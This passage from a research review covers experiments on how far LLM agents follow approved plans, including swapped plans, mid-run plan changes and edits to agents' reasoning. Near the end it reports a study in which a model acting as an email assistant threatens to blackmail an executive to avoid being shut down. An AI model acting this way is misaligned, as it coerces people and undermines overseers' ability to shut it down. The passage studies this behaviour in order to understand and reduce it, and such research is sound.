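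Each task's pair of plans had two wordings. For each wording, the researchers ran each plan twice and the task without a plan once. They did this with two executors, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.4 mini ("Mini"), for a total of 3,200 short runs, which they call decision windows (160 tasks × 2 wordings × 5 runs × 2 executors). A window ended at the read they were measuring or at another stopping point, such as a tool error or an attempted write. They kept every run in the analysis, including those in which the executor read something else, read both targets at once or replied without calling a tool.

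### Priority control and the removal contrast

Let A and B be the records that plans A and B put first, and let p_A be the probability that the executor chooses A. Li and colleagues compare two quantities:

- Priority control, the effect of switching plans: D_A = p_A(A plan) − p_A(B plan)
- The removal contrast, here for plan A: R_A = p_A(A plan) − p_A(no plan)

Adding and subtracting p_A(no plan) connects them:

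D_A = R_A + G_A, where G_A = p_A(no plan) − p_A(B plan)

G_A is the amount by which plan B lowers the default probability of A. The identity is arithmetic, so it holds for any executor. It shows that R_A can be tiny while D_A is large, if G_A makes up the difference.

This happened when Luna worked on the retail tasks. It chose A in 90.89% of runs under plan A, 84.90% with no plan and 0.26% under plan B:

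- D_A = 90.89 − 0.26 = 90.63 points
- R_A = 90.89 − 84.90 = 5.99 points
- G_A = 84.90 − 0.26 = 84.64 points

Changing the priority redirected the executor almost completely, but a tester who only removed plan A would conclude that the plan hardly mattered. Li and colleagues call this mistake the default trap. Detecting the rise from 84.90% to 90.89% would also take about 460 independent runs per arm, while a handful would be enough to detect the drop to 0.26%.

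The same pattern appeared in all six combinations of task and executor. The first three numeric columns give the percentage of runs in which the executor chose A, and the last three are in percentage points.

| Tasks and executor | Plan A | No plan | Plan B | D_A | R_A | R_B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, Luna | 90.9 | 84.9 | 0.3 | 90.6 | 6.0 | 91.4 |
| Retail, Mini | 81.3 | 75.5 | 4.4 | 76.8 | 5.7 | 76.3 |
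| Airline, Luna | 99.1 | 89.3 | 0.0 | 99.1 | 9.8 | 100.0 |
| Airline, Mini | 95.5 | 71.4 | 2.7 | 92.9 | 24.1 | 92.0 |
| AgentDojo, Luna | 85.4 | 66.7 | 18.1 | 67.4 | 18.8 | 48.6 |
| AgentDojo, Mini | 87.5 | 66.7 | 18.8 | 68.8 | 20.8 | 57.6 |

R_B is the removal contrast for plan B, measured by how often the executor chose B. It is large because the executors rarely chose B by default. Removal is a poor test of approved plans because they will often match the default, so removing one may change little even if the executor was following it.

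The two removal contrasts would add up to D_A if the executor always chose either A or B, but removing a plan can also change how often it does something else. For Luna in retail, 12.50% of runs had some other outcome without a plan, compared with 5.73% under plan B. Subtracting this 6.77-point difference from the sum of the two contrasts gives 5.99 + 91.41 − 6.77 = 90.63. For Mini in airline tasks, about 23 of the 92 points in R_B came from runs that had previously ended in neither A nor B, so in those runs plan B did more than settle which of the two records came first.

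These averages depend on which tasks are included. Luna's D_A in retail was 98.75 points on 20 archived conversations and 75.69 on 36 tasks the researchers added later by screening for reorderable reads. Individual tasks can show no control at all. In one, Luna asked for hotel prices first under either plan. Both plans included an instruction to find the highest-rated hotel under a price limit, which may have given it a reason to start with prices.

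### Reversing the list

The default itself depended on the order of the customer's account list. Li and colleagues took 40 retail and airline tasks in which A and B were the first and last records in the list, and presented the list either in its original order or reversed, changing nothing else. They added Gemini 3.8 Flash as a third executor and ran every condition three times, which gave 2,160 windows.

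Without a plan, reversing the list lowered the probability of choosing A by 63.3 to 98.3 points. For Luna in retail, the probability fell from 96.7% to zero. The executors had mostly been opening whichever record came first. Reversing the list did not change D_A, which was 100 points for five of the six combinations and 96.7 for the sixth.

Reversing the list order swapped the removal contrasts. For Luna in retail, R_A rose from 3.3 to 100 points and R_B fell from 100 to zero. A tester could therefore find that the same plan has almost no effect or the largest possible effect, depending on how a tool sorts its output. Anyone who reports a removal contrast should also report what the executor does by default and the order in which the records appeared.

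D_A was so close to its maximum that the experiment could hardly have detected an increase. The executor was also given the list and only had to pick a record from it. Still, this is good evidence that a stated priority can override a record's position in a list.

### Strong control without clear gains

Li and colleagues also ran 1,080 episodes to completion, covering 40 tasks, three executors, three plan conditions and three repeats. On the airline tasks, Gemini's first choice followed the plan perfectly (D_A = 100 points), but its success rate was 30.8% without a plan, 30.8% under plan A and 33.3% under plan B. It also used about 50% more tokens with either plan than without one.

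Results varied more on the 12 AgentDojo tasks, where the plans changed success by between −19.4 and +8.3 points. Gemini responded least to the priorities there (D_A = 33.3). It completed 100% of the tasks without a plan, 86.1% under plan A and 80.6% under plan B. These differences may not generalize from so few tasks in four simulated environments.

Switching between A and B had little clear effect on success, which is unsurprising because the researchers had chosen tasks in which either order was acceptable.

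### Which part of the plan does the work

Besides a priority, the plans in these experiments included preparation steps, policy reminders and a task description. To find out how much this additional text mattered, Li and colleagues ran 60 starting states with each of the two full plans, each priority sentence alone, a neutral plan that kept the shared text but gave no priority, and no plan. Three executors ran each combination three times, for a total of 3,240 windows.

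The priority sentence was enough without the rest of the plan. In retail and airline tasks, D_A was 86.7 to 100 points with the sentence alone and 80.0 to 100 with the full plan. Of the twelve comparisons between the two, counting D_A and D_B separately, only one had a confidence interval that excluded zero. In that comparison, Mini's D_B in retail was 10 points lower with the full plan. The intervals were not corrected for multiple comparisons, so one such result in twelve could easily be chance. But with 20 tasks per group, the experiment could have missed differences of about 10 points.

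The surrounding text still had an effect. On the airline tasks, the neutral plan raised Mini's probability of choosing A by 26.7 points compared with no plan. As with a sham plan, this result shows that a removal contrast can include the effect of receiving any guidance at all. Priority control largely avoids this problem because both plans contain the same guidance.

#### A single letter

Nakayashiki (2026), in *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory*, switched between two plans by changing one character. The prompt described both plans, one to offer discounts and one to simplify customer onboarding, and a letter in a separate field identified the active one. The model received six one-line notes from earlier sessions, each linked to a fuller record in an archive, and could check only one record before acting.

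Six models asked for the record behind the discount plan in 88.0% of runs when the letter selected that plan, 63.7% when no plan was active, and 10.0% when the letter selected the other plan. D was therefore 78.0 points, the sum of R (24.3) and G (53.7). Assigning the plan in a full sentence had a slightly larger effect, 84.0 points. Because the letter meant nothing without the plan descriptions, this is evidence that the models could look up the selected plan, but not that they could follow it without its text.

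The first analysis of these runs gave an effect of only 7.3 points. Nakayashiki had varied which letter stood for which plan so that a preference for one letter would cancel out. But the analysis compared letters rather than plans, so it cancelled the effect of the plan instead. A tester who varies labels this way has to translate them back into plans before comparing results.

#### A record number or a reason

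Other experiments by Nakayashiki changed how an instruction in the inherited notes identified the record to check. One version gave only the record's ID. Another, of the same length, gave a reason, describing it as a record that could rule out a direction the model wasn't currently planning to take. An earlier version of Nakayashiki's paper reports how many of 40 runs asked for the intended record:

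| Model | ID only | Reason only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna (each) | 40 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 | 40 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 19 |

A tester would have concluded that Opus 5 ignored the instruction completely if they had used only record IDs, but followed it every time if they had used only reasons.

The advantage of giving a reason was much smaller across nine other models, averaging 7.2 points, with an interval from 0.0 to 14.4. In a second scenario, about procurement, Opus 5 followed the bare ID in 5 of 25 runs, while every other model asked for the intended record in at least 23. Two of those models did so almost every time even without an instruction, so their results are weak evidence of whether they followed one.

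Opus 5 did worse when given both the reason and the ID than when given the reason alone. When Nakayashiki appended the ID in parentheses, Opus 5 asked for the record in 2 of 40 runs, down from 40 of 40, and in none in a repeat. In a later experiment, adding a line saying that the operator had set the priority and the model should follow it raised the count from 1 of 25 to 25 of 25. Nakayashiki doesn't claim to know the mechanism, and the added line combines a claim of authority with a direct command. Opus 5 may give little weight to a bare record ID in old notes when nothing shows who put it there.

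An approved plan usually has clearer authority. Li and colleagues, for example, supplied theirs through the channel applications use to instruct the model. Even so, a tester who finds a D near zero should try another way of identifying the target before concluding that the executor ignores its plan.

#### Working out what to do and doing it

Some plan steps name an action, such as opening the warranty record. Others give a rule, and the executor must work out the action before taking it. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, separated these two stages in Texas Hold'em poker. The models estimated both their chance of winning the hand and the pot odds, which are the chance of winning they would need to break even on a call. The rule was to fold if the chance of winning was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call.

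When the models stated their decision on a separate line, their action differed from it in only 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. Searching free text for phrases such as "should raise" had suggested disagreement rates of 22 to 26% for Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, mostly because the reasoning mentioned several options before settling on one. A tester comparing an executor's stated choice with its action should therefore ask for the choice in a fixed format.

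The step from the reasoning to the decision was less reliable. In 218 of 1,928 decisions (11%), Haiku made reasonable estimates and stated the rule correctly, but announced a decision that didn't follow from them. In one hand, it put its chance of winning at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167, so the rule required a raise. It called instead, citing the hand's "marginal strength". All but one of the 218 errors were too cautious. Wang attributes this to hedging, but the imbalance would be weaker evidence of hedging if the rule usually required a raise, because then almost any mistake would be cautious.

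Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically halved these errors, from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions. DeepSeek-Reasoner misapplied the rule in only 3.1% of its decisions without that instruction, so the weakness isn't common to all models.

Wang's comparison of decisions with actions is a form of surface matching. Wang did not change a stated decision to see whether the action would change with it. Still, the results suggest that an executor will follow "open the warranty record first" more reliably than "open whichever record is more likely to settle the claim". Putting the poker rule in the prompt, without asking the models to write out their reasoning, changed their agreement with the rule by only −6.6 to +5.2 points. Some of the disagreement came from poor estimates of the chance of winning, which would lower agreement even for a model that applied the rule perfectly.

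### Swapping an agent's own reasoning

The same design works on reasoning that an agent wrote for itself. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) asked Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B to archive unlocked log files without touching locked ones. They made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked at the start, and had the model write its reasoning separately for each. They then swapped the reasoning between the two histories and recorded the model's next command in each.

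| History and reasoning | Qwen3-8B moved the file (of 114 pairs) | Qwen3.5-9B moved the file (of 104 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Locked file, its own reasoning | 0 | 0 |
| Locked file, reasoning for the unlocked version | 43 | 41 |
| Unlocked file, its own reasoning | 45 | 41 |

With the swapped reasoning, the models moved a locked file almost as often as an unlocked one, even though the history in the prompt showed the lock. In the locked histories, the swap had an effect of 38 points for Qwen3-8B and 39 for Qwen3.5-9B. The effect could not have been much larger, because the reasoning often led to some other command first. When only the history changed, the choice to move the file changed in at most two pairs.

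Mouseli and Moayedi then edited only the statements about the lock in the model's reasoning, and the model's choice changed in only one pair. In a related experiment, they replaced the reasoning with an accurate table of which files were locked. Qwen3-8B still broke the rule in 32% of its attempts to move or delete a file, compared with 6% when it had its own reasoning. The models' actions apparently depended more on the reasoning's conclusion about what to do next than on its facts. This fits the finding that a single priority sentence can have most of the effect of a full plan.

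In another set of pairs, the file's lock changed once before the decision, and the announcement didn't give its new state. With the reasoning swapped, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file 39 times out of 122, up from 4. For Qwen3.5-9B, the count rose only from 7 to 12 out of 303. But Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning rarely led it to move the file in either version, and swapping two texts that lead to the same action can't show whether the action depends on them. Likewise, a small D in a plan test is evidence against dependence only if the two plans clearly call for different actions.

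### When the plan goes against a habit

The programming agents that Liu and colleagues studied were harder to redirect. One of the study's plans moved reproducing the bug from before the patch to after it. Devstral-small still reproduced the bug first in roughly nine runs out of ten, judging by its published compliance scores. DeepSeek-V3 often went straight from reading the code to patching it, as the new plan required, but it had also done this without a plan, so this is weak evidence that it followed the new order.

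The compliance score is a poor guide to this experiment, because the labeling rules never count a test written after the first edit as reproduction. An agent that obeyed the reordered plan could therefore score at most 0.83, while one that kept the old order and did nothing outside the plan would score 0.91. A direct comparison would be better:

D = p(test before first edit | standard plan) − p(test before first edit | reordered plan)

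Liu and colleagues also added phases to the plan. When the plan called for running the project's existing tests at the beginning and end, GPT-5 mini ran them first, while Devstral-small explored the code before running them. DeepSeek-V3 covered only 56 to 59% of the six planned phases on average. When the added phase was instead a closing summary, Devstral-small covered 99% of the phases in runs that fixed the bug and 94% in the others, so it must have written the summary in most runs. It could evidently follow a new step, at least one at the end that didn't interfere with its usual order of work.

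Liu and colleagues conclude that agents put effective workflows ahead of the prescribed order. That may be right, since reproducing a bug first helps an agent confirm what it needs to fix. But then the two plans weren't equally good for an agent that relies on reproduction. Devstral-small had a reason to depart from the reordered plan that an executor choosing between two equally acceptable reads doesn't have.

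### Why a one-line priority is easier to follow

An executor can follow a priority between two reads by making one choice, usually near the start of the run. To follow a workflow, it must keep the phases in order while error messages and file contents accumulate, and it could depart from the plan at each phase.

The defaults may also differ in strength. The executors in the list-order experiment mostly opened the first record listed, a preference that a small change in presentation could reverse. Reproducing a bug before patching it is standard practice, which a programming model has probably learned from many examples. A plan can presumably override an arbitrary preference more easily than a useful habit.

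The two studies also used different executors, tasks and measures, so none of these explanations is certain. A better comparison would give the same programming agent both kinds of instruction. One pair of plans would differ in which of two relevant files the agent opens first, and the other in whether it writes a test before or after the patch. If D were near 100 points for file order and near zero for test order, the agent's general tendency to follow plans couldn't explain the difference.

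### What the swap leaves out

Li and colleagues measured the order of harmless reads. An executor that follows the plan when choosing which record to open first may not follow it when choosing between a refund and a replacement. The shop could test this in a simulation, using complaints where its policy allows both remedies and the customer has no preference. One plan would call for a refund and the other for a replacement, and the measured outcome would be the executor's first write.

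Even swapping one read for another can have consequences when the executor can't make both. In one of Nakayashiki's scenarios, the archived record had changed since the model's note about it. An instruction that gave Opus 5 a reason to check that record raised the share of decisions that agreed with the record's current contents by 100 percentage points. The same instruction lowered the share by 32 points for Claude Fable 5.1. These figures come from a single business scenario with 25 runs per condition, but they suggest that redirecting one read can make a later decision better or worse.

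D also covers only the first choice. After opening the warranty record, the shop's executor will probably open the order record, and from then on the two sets of runs may be much the same. To find out whether the plan still affects later actions, the tester would have to record those too, especially the first write.

Even when D is large, some runs can match the plan without having needed it. Luna usually chose A without a plan, so many of its choices under plan A would probably have been the same anyway. The measured probabilities only put bounds on how many.

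The plans in Li and colleagues' experiments stayed in the prompt throughout, so D measures how an executor responds to a plan it can still read. In a long run, the surrounding software may shorten or summarize earlier text to save space, and the executor might lose access to the plan before it reaches the relevant step.

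## Changing the plan while the agent is running

Supervisors sometimes change a plan after work has begun. *Serving a Revisable World* (2026), a paper on the servers that run agents, gives the example of a user who asks a coding agent to change a program's interface, then partway through tells it to keep the interface and change only the code behind it. The surrounding software replaces the plan while the model is still working. A mid-run test measures whether an executor follows the new plan after carrying out part of the old one.

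### What is different partway through a run

By the time the plan is edited, the executor may have acted on the old plan by changing some records, and its earlier thoughts are still in its prompt. One of them might read "once I've confirmed the warranty, I'll send a replacement". If the executor ships a replacement despite the edit, it may be following the old plan from its own notes. Unchanged behavior is therefore weaker evidence that the executor ignores plans than it would be if the plan had been edited at the start of the run.

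The executor also can't undo some of its actions. If the kettle has already shipped, an executor that obeys a new instruction to refund the purchase gives the customer both the kettle and a refund. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) treats refunds, cancellations, emails and inventory adjustments as irreversible in its simulated retail back office. It lets a supervising model step in just before each one, which is the last moment when changing the plan can prevent the action.

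### Branching from a saved state

The procedure is:

1. Run the executor under the approved plan, saving the environment and the full prompt after every step.
2. Choose a step t and restore the state that followed it.
3. Make two copies. In one, send the executor a plan with different remaining steps. In the other, send the original plan again, in the same position and format.
4. In both copies, discard any action that the executor has chosen but not yet carried out.
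5. Continue each copy many times. Compare the next relevant action first, then the rest of the trajectory.

Let sₜ be the state of the environment, hₜ the log so far, P the original plan, and P′ a plan whose remaining steps call for action a where P calls for an alternative. The effect of the change is:

Dₜ = p(a | sₜ, hₜ, P′) − p(a | sₜ, hₜ, P)

Changing the plan partway through a run measures priority control from that point on. The tester should edit only the remaining steps. If the tester changes step 2 after the executor has carried it out, the plan no longer matches the log, and the executor may react to the mismatch.

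Sending the original plan again controls for the interruption and for the plan's new position near the end of the prompt. It is also needed because restarting a run can change its outcome. Canale and Soulis tested whether replacing a single action would rescue a failed run, and subtracted the success rate from replaying the agent's own action. They first restarted 143 recorded runs five times each, unchanged. In 40 of them, the agent repeated its original outcome in fewer than four of the five restarts. They had already screened the failed runs for consistency, so ordinary runs may be even less stable.

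Restoring the state can also go wrong. Canale and Soulis re-execute every recorded action and check that each observation matches the original exactly. That works in their environment because its tools always respond the same way. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, studied tools that failed at random. They restored 24 saved states and continued each with a fixed script in place of a model. The continuation differed from the original for 9 of the 24 states when the tools failed 5% of the time and for 20 when they failed 20%.

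Five copies restored from the same state always agreed with one another but differed from the original run. The snapshots had omitted the position in the random number sequence, so every copy resumed from the same wrong position. Saving the position removed all the differences. The final score never changed, so checking only the score would not have revealed the fault.

If both copies start from the same restored state, the comparison is fair even when neither reproduces the original run, but the tester can't use the comparison to claim what would have happened in that run. Copies of one saved state share the same history, so the test needs saved states from several runs.

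#### Choosing the moment

The tester should change the plan when the executor reaches a chosen stage, rather than at a fixed step number, because executors reach the same stage at different times. *DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) changed web agents' goals at milestones, such as seeing the first search results. Measured against the length of a run with the original goal alone, the first change came 57% of the way through on average, with a standard deviation of 28.5 percentage points. For a typical task, the earliest and latest agents were 36 points apart. In the shop, the tester should make the change when the order record appears in the log.

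Some runs will never reach the milestone that triggers the change. *Dynamic Task Update Benchmark (DTU-Bench)* (2026), a test of robots, records the changes in such runs as undelivered. *DynaRev* counts the requirements of those changes as unmet, so its scores mix failures to reach a change with failures to respond to it. The tester can safely leave undelivered changes out of the score.

### Whether the plan's influence fades

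A new plan may be easier to adopt if the old one has lost its influence. Liu and colleagues suggest that this happens as thoughts, file contents and error messages accumulate. Mehta and Datta looked for fading in hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes its input. Their method, replay pairing, works as follows:

1. An agent starts a household task in ALFWorld. Before its second action, a message asks it for a step-by-step plan. The request and the reply, together called the plan exchange, stay in the history, and the agent finishes the task. This is condition A.
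2. Condition B replays the same thoughts, actions and observations with the plan exchange left out.
3. Just before each action, the method records the model's hidden states in both conditions. The software discards whatever the model writes in condition B, so both histories continue with the actions from A.

The contrast between the two hidden states h_A and h_B is:

contrast = 1 − cos(h_A, h_B)

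A contrast of 0 means the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The contrast was below 10⁻⁸ before the plan exchange, as expected, because the histories were still identical.

In Llama-3.1-70B, the contrast averaged 0.453 over 80 tasks and 15 layers just before the agent's first action with the plan in its history. By the next action, it had dropped to 0.110. In Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 0.382 to 0.068 across 20 tasks. But in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons before it acts, the contrast grew over the run and reached about 0.13 by the last calls. Qwen3 was tested on only 15 tasks and its runs were longer, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it does show that the contrast doesn't fall in every model.

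#### What else could produce the fall

Mehta and Datta point out that the two histories differ in more than the plan's content. A's history is longer, its later tokens sit at different positions, and it contains an extra request and reply. These differences could increase or reduce the contrast, so the measured value isn't an upper limit on the effect of the plan's content. At the first action, the plan exchange is also the newest thing in A's history and is missing from B's, but by the second action both histories end with the same action and observation. Almost any inserted exchange might therefore make the contrast fall somewhat between the first action and the second, and a sham plan of the same length would show how large that fall is.

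The agent's thoughts are a further problem because they can repeat the plan. The replay copies them into condition B, so B may contain much of the plan even though the original exchange is missing. A small contrast could then mean that the agent is using the plan as repeated in its thoughts. Removing the thoughts from B alone doesn't solve this, because the histories would then differ in another way.

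If the original plan text no longer has much effect mid-run because the executor's thoughts repeat it, replacing that text will change little, even though the old plan still controls the executor. The contrast also concerns hidden states, which may change a lot without changing the next action, while a small change may be enough to alter the action when two options are nearly tied.

Mehta and Datta also examined 31 runs in which a model judge found that the agent had deviated from its plan. The contrast first fell below 0.05 an average of 4.45 steps before the first deviation. They don't present this as a usable warning signal, and it is weak evidence that fading caused the deviations. The contrast falls early in most Llama runs, so the drop would tend to come before a deviation even if the two were unrelated. Runs without deviations would be the natural comparison.

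A linear model predicted the contrast on unseen tasks better from hidden states (R² = 0.847) than from the number of steps since the plan (R² = 0.575), so whatever the contrast measures, it depends on more than elapsed time.

### What happened when the agent lost its history

In a separate experiment, Mehta and Datta deleted older messages while Llama-3.1-70B was working. Each version covered 30 ALFWorld tasks with five runs per task.

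| What the agent kept | Successful runs (of 150) | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 85 | 56.7% |
| System prompt and four latest messages | 33 | 22.0% |
| The same, plus the plan exchange | 31 | 20.7% |
| The same without the exchange, plus occasional plan reminders | 37 | 24.7% |

Deleting old messages also removed the agent's record of where it had been and what it had found, so the 35-point drop between the first two rows can't be attributed to losing the plan alone. Nor does the third row show that the plan was useless. An agent that still has the instruction to heat the mug may fail to find the mug because it has forgotten which cupboards it has searched. The versions also gave the model different amounts of text. And since the results for individual tasks no longer exist, Mehta and Datta could not calculate confidence intervals that allow for similar outcomes among runs of one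 task.

To isolate the plan's effect, the tester would need a version that deletes only the plan exchange. Even then, the agent's thoughts might preserve much of the plan. The experiment does support the advice that pinning the plan in the prompt is no substitute for keeping a record of the task so far.

### Reminders every five steps

Liu and colleagues took the opposite approach and reinserted the standard bug-fixing plan every five steps. The success rate rose for all four models, which the researchers attribute to the reminders pulling the agents back from side issues such as exploring unrelated directories.

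The results don't fit the fading explanation especially well, though it remains possible. Compliance improved for DeepSeek-V3 but stayed about the same for the other three models, so those three models' gains may have come from something other than closer adherence. DeepSeek-V3's runs were also short, with about 27 transitions between actions under the standard plan, compared with 179 for Devstral-small. Fading should have been a bigger problem for Devstral-small, but that model already complied closely, which left little room for improvement. Testing a reminder with only the words "keep working on the bug" would help separate the effect of the plan's content from the effect of interrupting and refocusing the agent.

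Mehta and Datta found no such benefit in ALFWorld. Across 30 tasks, repeatedly giving agents their plan changed the number they solved by at most one. The two studies used different models and tasks, and repetition may help when the plan is a general workflow for fixing bugs but not when it is a list of household actions.

If the software automatically repeats the plan as a reminder, a tester who swaps the plan mid-run has to change the reminder too. Otherwise, the executor will receive the old plan again a few steps after the new one.

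### Re-running an agent after one altered thought

In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh intervened on an agent's reasoning. After an agent based on GPT-4o answered a question, Khanzadeh reversed the logic of its first thought and had the agent continue from the altered version. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then scored how similar the new answer was to the original. The study counted a violation when the answer stayed much the same despite a substantial contradiction in the reasoning.

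| Questions | Average similarity | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.938 | 92% |
| Science | 0.970 | 96% |
| Mathematics | 0.671 | 20% |

In one case, the altered thought denied that humans were changing the climate, and the agent still gave almost the same answer as before. Khanzadeh concludes that the stated reasoning mostly did not determine the answers. But he also reports that the agents often identified the contradiction in a later step and returned to what they knew. Those agents had read the altered thought and rejected it, so an unchanged answer can mean either that the agent ignored the thought or that it rejected it. Errors in plans create the same ambiguity.

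The numbers are hard to rely on. The paper describes 500 questions but reports an overall violation rate of 76.7% from 30 audits, and the rates in the table can't come from those 30. Even with rounding, rates of 96%, 92% and 20% require at least 23, 12 and 5 audits, for a total of 40. The experiment also didn't re-run the agent from an unaltered thought for comparison, so some of the change in the mathematical answers may be chance.

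Khanzadeh altered only the first thought, and the tasks were questions rather than work with lasting effects. The experiment is a useful template for re-running an agent after an edit, and it provides modest evidence that an agent can cope with a contradiction when it already knows the answer. It provides little evidence about how an agent responds when a supervisor revises the plan.

### Studies that change the goal

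Published experiments that replace an approved plan during a run are rare. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language models classify notes on 41 papers about agent failures. One model labeled one paper as restoring an intermediate state and continuing the same agent, and the other labeled three. The closest precedent Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe is DoVer, a debugging method that edits plans or messages at a saved step and resumes the run.

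Several 2026 studies instead change the user's goal. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) started web agents on a mistaken request, replayed each run to 60% of its length, and inserted a correction. Claude Opus 4.5 then achieved the corrected goal in more than half of its runs within about 15 further actions, whereas almost no runs achieved it without the correction. This is good evidence that the correction changed the agents' behavior, although it doesn't show whether they would have done better with the right request from the start.

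*CALVIN-MAX* (2026) tested ten robot control models and found that robots completed a new task 9.4 percentage points less often when it replaced the old one mid-movement than when they received it at the beginning (interval 3.6 to 16.4). *DynaRev* found no consistent drop in scores when it revealed requirements gradually instead of all at once. Across 30 tasks and five models, the score improved in 32% of cases, fell in 28% and stayed the same in the rest. But those tasks only added requirements, so earlier work remained useful, which may not be true when the goal is replaced.

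*DynaRev* also provides some evidence on whether an agent's earlier reasoning makes it harder to adapt to changes. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, clearing the agent's history at each change left its average score almost unchanged (0.648, compared with 0.647). Keeping the history and rewriting all the instructions as one clean request raised the score to 0.718. The agent may have had more trouble reconciling successive instructions than setting aside its earlier reasoning, although clearing the history also removed useful observations, which could have cancelled out a benefit. A tester should at least send the revised plan as a complete list, since an amendment such as "ignore step 4 and refund instead" also requires the agent to reconcile instructions.

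Results from changing an executor's goal may overstate how readily it would adopt a new plan. An executor has less reason to follow a changed plan because it can often complete the task without doing so, whereas it fails the task if it ignores a changed goal.

### Missed, rejected or adopted

An executor that doesn't carry out the new plan may have missed the change, noticed it but kept to the old plan, or tried to adopt the new plan and failed. In the robot study, only 4 of the 38 runs that failed after a mid-movement change finished the old task instead, so a tester who assumed that every failed run had followed the old plan would misread most of them. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026), a separate paper with nearly the same title as Zou and colleagues' study, describes agents that put a corrected value into the wrong field of a tool call.

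An agent that only acknowledges the change hasn't adopted it either. Zou and colleagues describe a failed run in which a web agent was comparing walking and driving times when the user specified a new starting point. The old starting point stayed in the route form, so the agent reported times for the wrong journey.

An immediate response doesn't establish whether an agent will follow the changed plan. In *DynaRev*, a model judge found that agents adjusted their behavior right after 67 to 69% of the changes. The agents later met 59 to 72% of the new requirements where they had adjusted, and 47 to 70% where they hadn't. The gap was only 2 to 5 points for four of the five models. The judge probably got some verdicts wrong, which would narrow the measured gap, but the tester clearly has to look beyond the agent's next action.

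### The damaged kettle, with a change after step 2

Suppose the shop's executor has verified the customer's identity and read the order. The supervisor then changes step 4 from a replacement to a refund. The shop's policy allows both. The tester restores several recorded runs to this point and sends each copy a complete plan. To find out whether the executor read the message, the tester adds the same arbitrary reference to both versions of step 4: "Issue a replacement, reference K27" or "Refund the purchase, reference K27". The reference appears nowhere else, and the replacement and refund tools both have a field for it.

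With 100 hypothetical continuations of each kind, the first writes might be:

| First write | Original plan sent again | Plan changed to a refund |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 90 | 28 |
| Refund | 4 | 62 |
| Neither | 6 | 10 |

The change raises the probability of a refund by 58 percentage points (Dₜ = 62 − 4), which is strong evidence that the new plan affects the executor. The 28 replacements need a closer look:

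| Evidence in the run | Runs | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the refund step and explains why it is keeping the replacement | 9 | Noticed the change, kept the old plan |
| Says nothing about the change but enters K27 | 15 | Read the new step, kept the old remedy |
| Neither mentions the change nor enters K27 | 4 | Probably missed the change |

Without the reference, the tester could not have divided the 19 silent replacements into groups. The middle group is still somewhat uncertain, because an executor could copy the reference without taking in the rest of the line. The tester should also check the prompt in the last four runs, in case the software never delivered the new plan.

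The 62 refunds need checking too. An executor might issue the refund and then tell the customer to expect a new kettle, which was the plan before the change. That run counts as adoption at the first write but as a partial failure over the whole trajectory.

To measure the effect of timing, the tester can give other runs the refund plan from the start. If 91 out of 100 of these runs end in a refund, changing the plan midway lowers the refund rate by 29 points. The tester can then compare saved states in which the executor had already written that it would send a replacement with states in which it hadn't. A lower Dₜ in the first group would suggest that the executor's notes led it to continue with the old plan, although the two groups might differ in other ways.

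The tester can also make the same change later, for example after the executor reads the warranty record or just before its first write. If Dₜ falls with later changes, the executor becomes harder to redirect as it works. In a final version, the tester should send the refund plan after the replacement has shipped. A high refund rate would then be a bad sign, and the tester should count how often the executor tells the supervisor about the shipment before doing anything else.

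## Keeping edited plans natural

The tests so far assume that the executor responds to what an edited plan means, which may not hold if the edit produces text that no planner would write. Suppose the shop's plan has a fifth step, "tell the customer when the new kettle will arrive". The tester changes step 4 to "REFUND CUSTOMER NOW" but leaves step 5 unchanged. The executor may react to the capital letters, or to the contradiction between steps 4 and 5, instead of to the instruction.

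The oddity can push the result either way. If the executor dismisses the strange line as a mistake and follows the rest of the plan, it will look less dependent on the plan than it is. If the line disrupts the run, the executor may stop to ask or make a malformed tool call. Replacements then become rarer, which can look like dependence. These hypothetical counts, from 100 runs of each plan, illustrate both errors:

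| Plan | Replacement | Refund | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88 | 5 | 7 |
| Natural refund plan | 18 | 74 | 8 |
| Odd refund plan, mostly dismissed | 70 | 21 | 9 |
| Odd refund plan, disruptive | 30 | 12 | 58 |

Replacements fall by 70 points with the natural plan and 58 with the disruptive one, but refunds rise by 69 points with the first and only 7 with the second. A tester who counted only the lost replacements might conclude that the executor followed both plans. Counting the action that the new plan calls for, as priority control does, mostly guards against mistaking disruption for dependence. It doesn't help with the dismissed plan, where refunds rise by 16 points and a tester can't tell from the count whether the executor distrusts odd text or pays little attention to plans.

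### Edits that the author could have written

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) calls an edit to a model's reasoning on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the new text at that point. Other edits, such as a sentence that a researcher writes by hand or copies from a different context, are off-policy. Likewise, an edit to a plan is on-policy if the planner could plausibly have produced it.

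The researchers compared the two kinds of edit in a scenario where a model works as a company's email assistant. The model reads that the company will shut it down that afternoon and that the executive in charge is having an affair. In some runs, it threatens to expose him. The researchers inserted a sentence into its reasoning that might discourage the threat, such as an expression of doubt or an ethical concern. Some of these sentences were handwritten, and others came from another model's reasoning or from the same model's reasoning in other runs. For the on-policy version, the researchers had the model continue from the chosen point many times and kept sentences with the intended meaning, a method called resampling.

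The handwritten and transplanted sentences barely changed how often the model resorted to blackmail. The resampled sentences had larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. The same pattern appeared in a whistleblowing scenario.

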